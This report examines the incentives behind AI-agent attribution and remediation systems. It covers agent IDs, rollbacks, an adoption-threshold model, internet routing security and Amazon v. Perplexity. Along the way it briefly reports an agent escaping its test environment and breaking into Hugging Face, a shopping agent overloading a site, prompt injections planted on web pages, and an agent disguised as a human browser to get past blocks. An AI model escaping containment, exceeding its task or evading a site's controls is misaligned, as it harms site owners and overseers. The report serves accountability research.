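# Adoption of Attribution and Remediation Systems for AI Agents: Incentives and Coordination Problems

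## The systems in question and the parties that must adopt them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as browsing websites, buying goods or sending messages, on behalf of a person or organisation. Unlike a chatbot, which gives its output to a user who decides what to do with it, an agent acts directly on websites, accounts and other people. Attribution systems link those actions to the agent, account, person or company behind them. Remediation systems detect, report, stop, reverse or compensate for the harm that agents do. Engineers have built parts of both, and their spread now depends on companies and users, who have quite different reasons to adopt or refuse them.

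AI companies are rolling out agents that buy things online for consumers. Some retail sites accept these agents, while others, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

### One bad order, five parties

Suppose a café owner asks a shopping agent to buy forty white mugs from whichever small pottery sells them cheapest. The agent orders four hundred. While comparing prices, it reloads the pottery's stock page many times a second, all afternoon, until the site is so slow that customers cannot check out. A bookseller's website on the same rented server goes offline.

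The *developer* is the company that makes the agent product. The *deployer* is the café owner, who runs the agent and sets its task. The *model vendor* hosts the language model that the agent calls at each step, and keeps logs that link those calls to a customer account. The pottery is the *counterparty*, a term for anyone or anything an agent deals with, including websites, people and other agents. The bookseller is an injured third party who never dealt with the agent and may not know that one was involved.

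One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI makes ChatGPT Agent and runs the model underneath it. HubSpot, a business software company, instead uses OpenAI's models and lets its customers assemble agents from templates. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of thirty prominent agents, points out that with a product like HubSpot's, the platform cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect how the model behaves.

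A retailer's terms may determine who pays when an AI shopping assistant makes a mistake. Target is introducing an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini, and TechSpot reports that under the retailer's updated terms, customers might have to pay for items the assistant orders by mistake.

The mug order comes with a card number and a delivery address, so the pottery knows whom to contact, but the flood of page requests comes with neither. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the same case, in which a misconfigured price-monitoring agent overwhelms someone else's service, and attributes the difficulty to evidence being split between two parties. The pottery has the requests and the network addresses they came from. The model vendor has the session and the account, but its logs record only calls to the model, not what the agent then did to the pottery's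 site. Neither can link the requests to the account on its own. If the account belongs to the developer, the developer's own records are also needed to identify the café owner.

A far more serious case occurred in 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its evaluations. Nobody knew whose agent it was until the two investigations were connected, because nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to find OpenAI and ask it to step in. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already solve single cases like this by combining platform records, payment trails and legal process. They worry about volume, because each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations,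 and one as minor as a pottery's slow website is unlikely to get one.

### What each system would do

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) group the proposed remedies as *agent infrastructure*, meaning technical systems and shared protocols that are outside agents and shape how they interact with the world. They compare it to traffic lights and roundabouts, which improve road safety by changing driving conditions for everyone rather than by training individual drivers. They sort the infrastructure by three functions, which are attribution, interaction and response (their word for remediation).

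They place three systems under attribution. *Identity binding* authenticates the legal identity of a human or corporation and links it to an agent or the agent's actions. In the example, it would link the afternoon's page requests to the café owner in a record that someone could open later.

*Certification* makes, verifies and revokes claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without human approval. The pottery could turn away any agent without a certificate showing that a person approves each purchase. But certificates are only as reliable as the certifier. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

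An *agent ID* identifies one running agent and can carry other information, including certificates and a link to the deployer. Network addresses identify agents poorly because they change and many users can share one. With an ID, the pottery could see that ten thousand requests came from the same agent and block only that agent. If the agent had split its price search among several sub-agents, the ID could connect those too.

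The interaction group is more varied. *Agent channels* give agents a separate entrance to a service, which the pottery could close for the afternoon while human customers kept shopping. *Oversight layers* detect actions that need review and let a person step in, so the café owner would see "quantity: 400" before paying. An oversight layer that covers only payments would not have affected the page requests. The group also includes communication protocols, which let agents from different companies exchange messages, and commitment devices such as escrow.

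Remediation covers what happens afterwards. *Incident reporting* lets people or agents file reports, and includes ways to filter out the spurious ones and act on the rest. The pottery and the bookseller would each report a failure at the same hour, and the developer would learn of a fault that its own monitoring might never detect. A *rollback* voids or undoes an action. Here it would cancel the order for mugs and return the money. A rollback can't restore the bookseller's lost afternoon, so the only remedy left for that is compensation.

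### Traceable without being publicly named

Chan and colleagues are explicit that identity binding, which links an identity to an agent, does not require showing that identity to the public. An agent is *traceable* if someone with a legitimate reason can find its deployer, even if the websites it visits see no name. Similarly, a passer-by can read a car's number plate, but the registry holds the driver's identity. For agents, a trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it on proper request, much as internet providers share customer details in criminal investigations. Alternatively, the agent could show only that some real person is accountable for it.

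Chocron and colleagues propose an attribution method in which the agent carries no identifier. An authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team, plants a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, such as an odd product name on a pottery business's stock page. The body then asks the model vendor to search its logs from a narrow time window for that phrase. The method works only for agents whose model runs on a vendor's servers.

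How much someone needs to know about an agent's identity depends on what they will use the information for. To slow the flood of requests, the pottery needs to know which ones share a source, and an arbitrary number identifying each source would be enough. To recover its lost sales, it needs a person or company it can bill. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) similarly distinguishes between a piece of software, one running instance of it and the human user, and adds that a site can confirm that an agent is authorized to do something without learning who authorized it.

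She worries that the separation will fail. If different sites can match the identifiers they receive, they can piece together a person's activity across all of them, and an agent's instructions reveal more than a browsing history does. She imagines a traveller whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview that their employer does not know about. No airline needs all of this information, but a badly designed identifier could let someone assemble it. Whether an agent can be traceable without its user being named therefore depends on engineering choices that standards bodies are still making.

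### Systems that work alone and systems that need other users

Chan and colleagues separate systems by how much they depend on wide adoption when discussing which infrastructure to build first. An agent ID is useful only if other parties can recognise it, and a communication protocol works only if both sides use it. They say oversight layers and rollbacks help with malfunctioning agents immediately, even if few others adopt them.

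The café owner's approval screen works from the day it is switched on, whatever software the pottery runs. If an oversight layer fails to spread, it is because it costs too much, is a nuisance to use, or protects people other than those who would pay for it. An agent ID can also fail because of a *network effect*, meaning that a system becomes more valuable to each user as more others use it. The first developer to issue IDs bears the cost while almost no websites read them, and the first website to read them finds almost no agents carrying them. Each side can sensibly wait for the other, and this coordination problem may leave a system that both want unused.

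Rollbacks fit the standalone group less well than that account suggests. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the person undoing the change must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. If the agent garbles the café's own stock spreadsheet, restoring a saved copy can meet all three. The mug order fails the second condition because the pottery has to agree to cancel, and it fails the third as soon as someone there reads the order.

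Their count of real tools suggests that exact restoration is rarely possible. They labelled 536 tools that agents can call, of which 203 do more than read information. Of those 203, they put only 31 in the class for exact restoration and 115 in the least recoverable class. The labels are drafts, but a check gave no reason to think they were too pessimistic. One of the two authors re-rated a sample that contained all 31, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and rated only two tools in the whole sample as exactly restorable.

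A rollback is standalone when it affects only the deployer's own files and shared when it involves a purchase, a payment or a message. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, explains that effects like these often cannot be literally undone because they are not the agent's to take back. Sellers also have commercial reasons to resist cancellations.

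Incident reporting falls in between. A developer can collect complaints about its own product without anyone else's cooperation, but a complaint about someone else's agent needs a recipient who will act on it and a way to identify the agent. Remediation depends on attribution in this respect. Chan and colleagues note that after an encounter with an anonymous agent, the counterparty may have nothing useful to report.

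| System | Who has to take part | What it does if nobody else joins |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight layer | Developer or deployer | Works in full |
| Rollback of the deployer's own files | Developer or deployer | Works in full, given a saved copy |
| Rollback of a purchase or message | Deployer and counterparty | Fails unless the counterparty agrees |
| Incident reporting | Whoever reports, and a body that acts on reports | Covers the adopter's own product only |
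| Identity binding | Deployer, holder of the identity record, and whoever may ask for it | Leaves a record that nobody consults |
| Certification | Certifier, developer, and counterparties that check | Gives counterparties no reason to treat the agent differently |
| Agent ID | Agents that carry it and counterparties that recognise it | Almost nothing |
| Communication protocol | Both ends of the exchange | Nothing |

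### How much of this exists

Staufer and colleagues provide the best count of what developers had built, based on the public documentation of their thirty agents at the end of 2025. Twenty of the thirty documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Seven published stable identifiers that a website could check, and one, ChatGPT Agent, put a cryptographic signature on its web requests. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. For 21 of the thirty, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties that they were dealing with an AI. These figures are a year old and rely on company documentation, not on product tests. Still, the ordering is what one would expect from the network effect, since the most common feature, a way to pause or stop the agent, helps a product's own users whether or not anyone else adopts it.

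Since then, attribution has drawn the most agreement, chiefly around credentials designed for agents, but it is far from settled. Flanagan wrote on 1 December 2026, after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, that working groups were still sorting out whether an identifier refers to a program or to one running copy of it. A separate exploratory session covered tracing delegated actions from agent to agent. Protocols for communication and tool use have spread faster, and twenty of the thirty agents in the index already supported the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools.

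Detection and remedy are less mature. Monitoring mostly happens inside individual products, where an outsider such as the pottery cannot see it, and common formats for recording what agents do are only now emerging. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* covers, 27 offer a rollback mechanism. That number reflects research more than products, but it is low for something that supposedly benefits even a lone adopter. This may be partly because the rollbacks people most want, those of payments and orders, need the other side's consent.

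## Who pays, who gains, and how many others must join first

If the pottery agrees to cancel the order for four hundred mugs, it loses a sale and the café owner gets the money back. In many attribution and remediation systems, one party likewise loses while another gains. The table below lists what each party would have to do, what it would give up and what it would get. The last column lists gains to outsiders, which a company has no commercial reason to count when deciding whether to join.

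| Party | What it would do | What it pays | What it gains | Gains to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Build approval screens and undo functions, issue agent IDs, take incident reports | Engineering time; bad publicity when a fault leads back to its product | A product that people trust with more tasks; entry to sites that demand an ID | Sites can block one faulty agent and leave the rest alone; rivals learn from its incidents |
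| Deployer | Attach its identity to its agent | Some privacy; sites may block or charge an agent they recognise; injured parties may sue | Entry to sites that refuse anonymous agents | Injured parties have someone to bill |
| Model vendor | Keep logs, search them, answer requests | Staff time; customers who dislike searches of their logs | Earlier warning of misuse | Counterparties learn whose account a harmful agent used |
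| Counterparty | Check IDs, report incidents, accept cancellations | Software; sales to agents it turns away; orders that may not stick | Less abusive traffic; someone to claim against | Other sites hear of a bad agent sooner |
| Injured third party | Nothing, since it had no dealings with the agent | Nothing | Compensation, or a quicker end to the harm, if the others have joined | None |

Many of these entries come from Chan and colleagues, who note what might help or hinder the adoption of each system. Some drawbacks are easy to overlook. Attackers could use a leaked log of agent IDs to learn which users are worth robbing and which websites their agents visit most, and therefore where to plant malicious instructions. Merchants that accept rollbacks would find it harder to predict demand. Users who can undo anything also have less reason to watch their agents, and whoever runs the rollback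 bears the consequences.

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, use the term "loser" for a party whose costs exceed its own benefits even though its joining leaves the group better off. In principle, those who gain could pay the losers to join, but when thousands of users each gain a little, nobody is in a good position to collect the money.

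### What companies have reason to build

Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, uses this kind of reasoning to predict that private companies will supply most of these systems without government help. Buyers prefer agents they can control, so he expects developers to build spending limits, previews and undo functions. Website operators want to keep out spam and scrapers without turning away paying customers' agents, and developers want their agents to be able to complete tasks on websites, so he also expects tools that meet these needs.

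Chan is less hopeful about systemic risk, meaning failures that spread across many companies at once. Suppose several businesses manage their stock with the same agent, and an attacker plants a hidden instruction on a supplier's website that hijacks the agent at every one of them. Companies could catch this sooner by pooling anonymised records of what their agents do. But few customers will choose an agent because its maker contributes to such a pool. He points out that the United States created its council for monitoring financial stability only after the 2008 crisis, and standardised emergency trading halts only after the 1987 crash. He also mentions a counterexample, in which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arranged an information-sharing agreement among leading AI companies.

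His reasoning about user control fits the survey by Staufer and colleagues, in which most agents documented a way to pause or stop. But developers may not supply as much control as users want. Chan worries about default spending limits that are too high and undo functions that are hard to find. Chan and colleagues compare this to social media, where companies have not let people turn down sensational content, even though this would make the product more pleasant. They suggest that lost advertising revenue could be a reason. A developer that earns money when its agent buys something has a similar reason to make approval screens easy to skip.

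The prediction about websites is less certain because it combines two different interests. A developer wants its agent to get into the site, while the site's operator wants to know whose agent it is. Some of the surveyed products present their agents as an ordinary Chrome browser, which serves only the developer's interest. Many more of the products supported the Model Context Protocol, which helps both sides of a connection, than published stable identifiers. So developers may have an incentive to make agents work on websites without having one to identify them. Chan expects companies that sell anti-bot services to enforce identification, but he is unsure how long that can work as agents become harder to fool.

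Chan's reasoning about systemic risk seems right, but it may support a weaker conclusion than it first appears to. Internet network operators eventually adopted a security system with mostly collective benefits, although it took well over a decade.

### A small model of who joins

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It assumes that all deployers are alike and all counterparties are alike. A deployer identifies its agent when

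**y(B + U − D) + M − E > c**

and a counterparty checks for identification when

**xV > k**

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| x | Share of agents that identify themselves | Varies |
| y | Share of counterparties that check | Varies |
| B | Deployer's gain from recognised access | 8 |
| U | Penalty that counterparties put on unidentified agents | 0 |
| D | Deployer's loss when counterparties block or charge an agent they recognise | 3 |
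| M | Legal penalty that the deployer avoids by identifying | 0 |
| E | Added liability from being traceable | 0 |
| c | Deployer's cost of identifying | 2 |
| V | Value of checking, if every agent identified itself | 10 |
| k | Counterparty's cost of checking | 3 |

The share y multiplies B, U and D because all three depend on websites reading the identifier. If no website reads it, it cannot gain an agent access, spare it a penalty or get it blocked. M and E are outside the bracket because a court or regulator can act on a record of who ran an agent even if no website checked it.

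With the example values, the deployer's condition becomes 5y > 2, so identifying its agents is worthwhile once more than 40% of counterparties check. The counterparty's condition becomes 10x > 3, so checking is worthwhile once more than 30% of agents identify themselves. These percentages are the two *adoption thresholds*, the shares of others who must already take part before joining is worthwhile.

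| Share of the other side taking part | Deployer's net gain from identifying | Counterparty's net gain from checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2 | −3 |
| 20% | −1 | −1 |
| 40% | 0 | +1 |
| 60% | +1 | +3 |
| 100% | +3 | +7 |

If nobody takes part, the first café owner to identify an agent pays 2 and gets nothing, and the first pottery to check for identification pays 3 and finds none. Neither has a reason to go first, and a few enthusiasts on either side would not change that. If everybody takes part, both sides are better off than if nobody did, and they remain so if a few leave. For example, a deployer still nets 2.5 if a tenth of the websites leave. Universal adoption and no adoption are therefore both stable, and the same people with the same preferences could end up with either.

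A change on one side can move the system from one outcome to the other if it lasts long enough. Suppose 45% of websites start checking because they all use the same traffic filter. Deployers now gain slightly by identifying their agents, so the share who do, x, starts to rise. Until x passes 30%, those websites lose money on checking. If they stop before then, the deployers who joined no longer gain by identifying their agents.

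Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, worked out this pattern for communications services in 1974. A new service with too few subscribers can lose them all, even if it would have sustained itself with more. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, described network effects for products in general. In agent identification, the effect is indirect. When another café identifies its agent, the café owner benefits only because the pottery now has more reason to check.

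In *Standardization, Compatibility and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) examined whether firms might keep an outdated standard even when they would all be better off switching. They found that firms with identical preferences and complete information do not. If the firms choose in turn, the last one will switch once all the others have. The firm before it knows this and switches too, and the same reasoning runs back to the first. But when firms are unsure what the others want, they can stay with the old standard because each may be willing to follow but unwilling to go first. Farrell and Saloner call this *excess inertia*.

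Agents seem closer to the uncertain case. A developer cannot easily tell how much an online shop loses to badly behaved bots, so it does not know whether the shop would read an agent's ID, and the shop does not know how many developers would supply one.

Differences between real deployers also make adoption easier. A wholesaler that depends on its purchasing agents might put the gain from recognised access at 30 instead of 8, and would then identify its agents once about 7% of websites check. Those agents may bring in the websites with the most to gain, which may bring in deployers with a little less at stake. Under Ozment and Schechter's formal condition for adoption without outside help, there must be some order of joining in which each new member benefits, given only those who joined before it. Adoption stops when the next potential member would still lose by joining.

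They also identify a difficulty specific to authentication, which means proving who sent a message. Someone who receives an unsigned message usually cannot tell whether it is a forgery or comes from an honest sender who has not adopted signatures. A recipient who accepts unsigned messages loses most of the benefit of checking, but one who rejects them cuts off everyone who has not joined. The pottery would face the same problem if its checks meant refusing every unidentified agent, since some belong to real customers. If this would cost it 4 in lost sales when no agents identified themselves, and proportionately less as more did, its condition would become 10x > 3 + 4(1 − x), and its threshold would rise from 30% to 50%.

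### When more members do not help

In the example, deployers stay out because too few websites check, even though they would gain if everyone joined. This is a *coordination failure*. It requires B + U to be larger than D, so that being recognised benefits the deployer on balance.

If D rises from 3 to 9, because websites that recognise agents mostly block or charge them, each website that checks costs the deployer more than it brings in. Identification still costs the deployer 2 when no websites check, but the cost rises to 3 when all of them do. This is a *conflict of interest*, in which B + U is smaller than D, so a larger network leaves the deployer worse off. Publicity campaigns and standards meetings can't fix it, because the deployers who stay out are right that identification would leave them worse off.

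At intermediate values of D, recognition benefits the deployer, but by less than identification costs. If D is 7, for example, recognition is worth 1 and identification costs 2, so identification would not be worthwhile even if everyone checked. If cheaper tools lowered c to 0.5, it would become worthwhile once the rate of checking passed 50%.

Adoption can be good overall even when there is a conflict of interest. With D at 9 and everyone taking part, each deployer loses 3 and each counterparty gains 7, so the deployers are losers in Ozment and Schechter's sense. If there is one counterparty for each deployer, a discount worth 4 for identified agents would leave the deployer ahead by 1 and the counterparty ahead by 3. But each counterparty would rather other counterparties paid for the discount, since its own offer hardly affects whether a deployer identifies its agent.

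These cases call for different remedies, but they look the same from outside because in each, few agents identify themselves and few websites check. Telling them apart requires knowing what happens to agents that do identify themselves.

### Ways over the threshold

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get a security technology past its adoption threshold. Two are legal or contractual mandates, and the other four change what early adopters pay or receive.

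The most reliable way to lower the adoption threshold is probably a benefit that does not depend on anyone else adopting. SSH, a protocol for controlling a distant computer securely, spread easily because an organisation got nearly the full benefit by switching its own machines, and because the new command worked much like the ones it replaced. Companies similarly first bought fax machines to connect their own offices. A business that runs hundreds of agents might want IDs in its own records just to find out which agent deleted a file. In the model, a standalone benefit of 1 lowers the deployer's threshold from 40% to 20%, and anything above 2 removes it.

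But internal use may not lead to wider use. IPsec, a set of standards for encrypting and authenticating internet traffic, was adopted in the private networks that employees use to reach their employer's systems. Ozment and Schechter observe that this did little to encourage its use elsewhere, because only the organisations that adopted it benefited. IDs that a company designs only for its own records could also fail to spread, particularly if outsiders can't read them.

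*Bundling* attaches the new system to something people already want. An agent ID could come with the credential that lets an agent pay, so the café owner gets both together. Ozment and Schechter advise choosing a companion product that is useful to early adopters. If the companion also depends on wide adoption, early adopters still have little reason to join.

A *subsidy* lowers the cost of joining. Halving c from 2 to 1 lowers the deployer's threshold to 20%, but a deployer that joins before any websites check still loses 1. To get adoption started, a subsidy has to cover the whole cost for early joiners. It can stop once enough websites check, so a short, generous subsidy may achieve more than a small permanent one.

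With *joint commitment*, a group large enough to pass the threshold agrees to join together. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) contrasts standards committees, where members negotiate before anyone makes a binding choice, with a leader that commits first and hopes others follow. Agent developers can use either approach, but negotiation takes effort because someone has to recruit the partners, draft the agreement and make sure they all keep it.

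Adoption can also stall when only some parties are pushed to adopt. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, the secure version of the protocol that delivers web pages, and merchants and banks adopted it. But in 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 of the certificates HTTPS requires, compared with 40 million registered .com names. Blogs gained little from shops' use of HTTPS, and browsers still defaulted to the insecure version. HTTPS has since become normal across the web. Chan suggests that cheaper encryption was one reason. Browsers also now warn people about sites without HTTPS, which is a penalty of the kind U represents.

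### Internet routing as a measured case

Internet routing has a long history of two groups that each needed the other to join. The internet's tens of thousands of separate networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, but BGP has no built-in way to check these announcements. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route to YouTube's addresses. A larger carrier passed the announcement on, and YouTube's traffic from around the world went to Pakistan for about two hours.

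The remedy is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI). The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the networks that may announce it, and other networks drop announcements that conflict with the record. Signing a record is like giving an agent an ID, and checking announcements against it is like reading that ID. Agent IDs therefore face much the same adoption problem as RPKI. Signing protects nobody unless other networks check the records, and those networks have nothing to check until address holders sign.

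Engineers began work on RPKI in 2006 and standardised it in 2012. *Identifying Current Barriers in RPKI Adoption* (Testart, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) found that signed records covered 12% of IPv4 address blocks in January 2019 and 52% by August 2024. The share of all blocks, IPv4 and the newer IPv6, whose announcements match their records rose from 54.0% in September 2025 to 70.3% in September 2026, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026).

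Checking has spread very differently. To measure it for *RoVista+*, Chung (2026) and his team announced a block of their own addresses, then published a record that deliberately named the wrong network as the authorised source. They gave this false record to one checking server at a time. Networks that then lost contact with the team's machines were either checking for themselves or getting their routes from a carrier that did. Timing helped to separate the two, since 94 networks behind the American carrier Comcast lost contact at the same moment.

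Chung measured 21,827 networks and found that only 1,127, or about 5%, checked for themselves. *Beyond origin validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites another study of more than 28,000 networks, which found that 12.3% had full protection and 36.2% did no checking at all.

False announcements now barely spread, even though few networks check them. IPinfo compared how many of the routers that feed public monitoring projects could see each block of addresses. A typical block that matched its record was visible from 596 routers, while one that conflicted with its record was visible from two. This is because nearly all of the largest carriers check, as Testart and colleagues report, and they protect the smaller networks behind them. So y in the model should probably measure the share of traffic that passes through someone who checks. A few large companies can take y over the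 threshold even if most counterparties do nothing.

The timing is consistent with networks having waited to sign their records until someone would check them. Testart and colleagues note that earlier studies of RPKI, the latest from 2019, came before the major carriers began checking. Coverage more than quadrupled in the following five years. This doesn't prove that checking caused signing, because governments and industry groups were also promoting RPKI.

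Testart and colleagues found lower coverage among small networks, which have fewer staff to manage the records, and among universities and government bodies, which have less to gain. Coverage also varied by region. Each regional registry of internet addresses designed its own signing procedure, and IPv4 coverage in 2024 ranged from 73% in the registry for Europe and the Middle East to 28% in Africa's. Most networks had signed either nearly everything or nearly nothing, which suggests that much of the effort is in getting started.

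Signing also has risks. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* recounts how North Korea took its entire small internet offline with a misconfigured record.

The latest jump came mostly from China, where the national internet registry published signed records for the country's large providers from April 2026. Kentik reports that coverage there rose from 4% to 81% by July. By IPinfo's count of addresses, China supplied almost 60% of the world's gain over the year. The share outside China rose by 5.2 percentage points, slightly less than the year before. The registry did most of the work, which probably acted like a very large subsidy for each Chinese provider.

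Voluntary commitment has a more mixed record. MANRS is a programme whose members promise to follow good routing practice. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory and Snijders, 2024) reported in May 2024 that signed records covered a majority of IPv4 routes for the first time. A note introducing the article put coverage among MANRS participants at 71%, but these networks may have been more careful before they joined. China Telecom joined in late 2020, and Kentik finds no major leak involving a Chinese telecom company since then, but China's coverage stayed close to zero until the registry acted.

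A system's design affected adoption at least as much as persuasion did. BGPsec would verify the whole path of a routing announcement instead of only its origin, but Servillo and colleagues describe it as essentially undeployed. Any network on the path that has not adopted it strips out the security information, so it provides almost no benefit until close to 100% of networks adopt it. A scheme that traces a task through a chain of AI agents could have the same weakness if a single agent can break the trail by dropping the record.

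ASPA, a newer and less demanding way to check paths, lets each network publish a list of its upstream providers. Networks have been able to publish these records through the regional registries since December 2025. *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 4,136 networks had published 4,139 records by 16 November 2026. That is still a small minority of networks, but Servillo and colleagues cite an analysis in which adoption by a few well-placed networks cuts the number of networks affected by routing leaks by up to 96%.

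Signing benefits the signer differently in routing than in agent identification. IPinfo found that blocks of addresses without any signed record were visible from 595 of the monitored routers, against 596 for those with a valid one. Networks therefore lose almost no reach by leaving their addresses unsigned and none by signing them, so U and D in the model are both close to zero. Signing instead protects a network from others who falsely claim its addresses.

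A developer could get something similar by publicly promising that all its agents sign their requests, so that websites could safely reject unsigned requests that use its name. Ozment and Schechter proposed this kind of public statement for authentication in general. It would help against impostors, but websites would still have to decide how to treat agents that claim no name. An agent that gives its name also risks having a website use that name to turn it away. Network operators didn't face that risk, and they still needed twelve years from the standard to reach half coverage.

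## What an agent loses by identifying itself early

Amazon's website, like most others, has a robots.txt file that names automated visitors and states which pages each may fetch. In August 2025 Amazon added six AI crawlers to the file, including ones from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). In November it added two from OpenAI, including ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question. Modern Retail (2025) cites a working paper in which OpenAI's economists say such agents help answer about 50 million shopping queries a day.

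Amazon could write those rules because OpenAI had given its agents names. Robots.txt has no legal force, and bots can ignore it, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out. Its rules therefore only hurt agents that identify themselves and comply, not those that look like an ordinary Chrome browser. OpenAI also made the only product in Staufer and colleagues' survey that signed its web requests, so one of the more open developers was among the easiest to exclude.

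Meta's assistant Muse, launched in September 2026, gave Amazon no name to list in robots.txt (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*), but Amazon blocked it by other means. Comparing Muse with ChatGPT-User is imperfect because ChatGPT-User reads pages while Muse shops for people. A proper test would send the same agent to the same shops with and without its label.

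### Refusals, charges and worse service

Websites also refuse agents that behave well. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising if agents view its pages instead of people, because targeted advertising needs a person to see it. Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Polite, accurate agents cause both problems as much as clumsy ones do, so a developer cannot escape a block just by improving its product.

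Once a site can recognize an agent, it can also charge it. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which filters traffic for millions of websites, announced a trial called pay per crawl. A site in the trial can admit a crawler free, refuse it, or set a price for each page, and the crawler has to prove who it is before it can pay. Around the same time, Cloudflare let sites block AI bots only on the parts that carry advertisements. Both measures were aimed mainly at crawlers that collect text, but a shop could charge or block purchasing agents in the same way.

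A shop could instead let a recognised agent in but treat it worse, for example by leaving out discount codes or slowing its pages down. The café owner would have trouble noticing, because only the agent sees the page.

### Costs that do not depend on honest websites

Identifying early can be costly even if no shop checks the identifier, because the standards are unfinished. The working groups that Flanagan described are still deciding whether an identifier belongs to a program or to one running copy of it. A developer that issues one identifier per product now may have to replace it with one per copy, then help every website that reads the old identifiers switch to the new ones. If there is an even chance of having to do the work twice, the expected cost of identifying, c in the adoption model, rises from 2 to 3, and the share of counterparties that must check identifiers to make identifying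 worthwhile rises from 40% to 60%. A developer that waits avoids this risk and can copy whatever worked for others.

Users lose some privacy too. When an agent shops from a logged-in account, the shop already knows the customer's name, so it learns from the label only that the customer uses a shopping agent and which company provides it. On sites without a login, the label could reveal more. If an agent checks the price of a coffee grinder every morning and buys it the day it drops below £100, the shop can infer the user's limit, provided it can tell that the same agent made all those visits. A fresh identifier for each visit would hide the pattern, but it would also prevent a site from recognising an agent that overwhelmed it the day before.

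A label that names the product also helps attackers. Someone who knows a trick that works on one product can build a page that shows malicious instructions only to that product and looks normal to people and other agents. Attackers can sometimes guess which product an unlabelled agent is from how it moves through a page, but with a label they don't have to guess.

### When blocking puts the threshold out of reach

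In the adoption model, with no legal penalties on either side, the deployer's threshold is c divided by (B + U − D). The table varies only D, the deployer's loss from being blocked or charged once recognised, and keeps the other values from the earlier example.

| D | What recognition is worth at each site that checks | Share of sites that must check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 40% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% |
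| 5 | 3 | 67% |
| 6 | 2 | 100% |
| 7 | 1 | 200% |

A threshold of 200% is impossible to reach. The threshold also rises faster as D grows. Raising D from 3 to 4 adds ten percentage points, while raising it from 6 to 7 adds a hundred. Modest increases in blocking could therefore have little effect at first but then end voluntary identification.

One large retailer can cause much of that increase. D is an average over the places a deployer wants its agent to go, weighted by their importance, so hundreds of potteries that welcome agents might not make up for Amazon treating them badly. If 40% of a deployer's purchases are at a retailer where it loses 13 from being recognized, and it loses 3 everywhere else, the average is 7.

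### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet. Its optional agent, which the courts have called the Assistant, can find products on Amazon and buy them through the user's account. SiliconANGLE reported that about a year before the dispute over Comet reached court, Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using agents in its store, and that Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet.

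Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to adopt a *user-agent string* that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. A user-agent string is the line in a web request that names the program sending it. Amazon already knew who the shoppers were because Comet's users were logged in, but it wanted to know when an agent was doing the shopping so that it could refuse the agent.

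Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, after it had tried and failed to keep Comet out, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf, and alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get past technical barriers. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising and upselling.

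Amazon's main claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the principal American law against hacking. The act makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation, and lets injured parties sue. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She drew on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had held a company liable for acting on Facebook through users' accounts. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, explains that users had consented to Comet, but she treated Amazon's permission as separate from theirs, and Amazon had withdrawn it.

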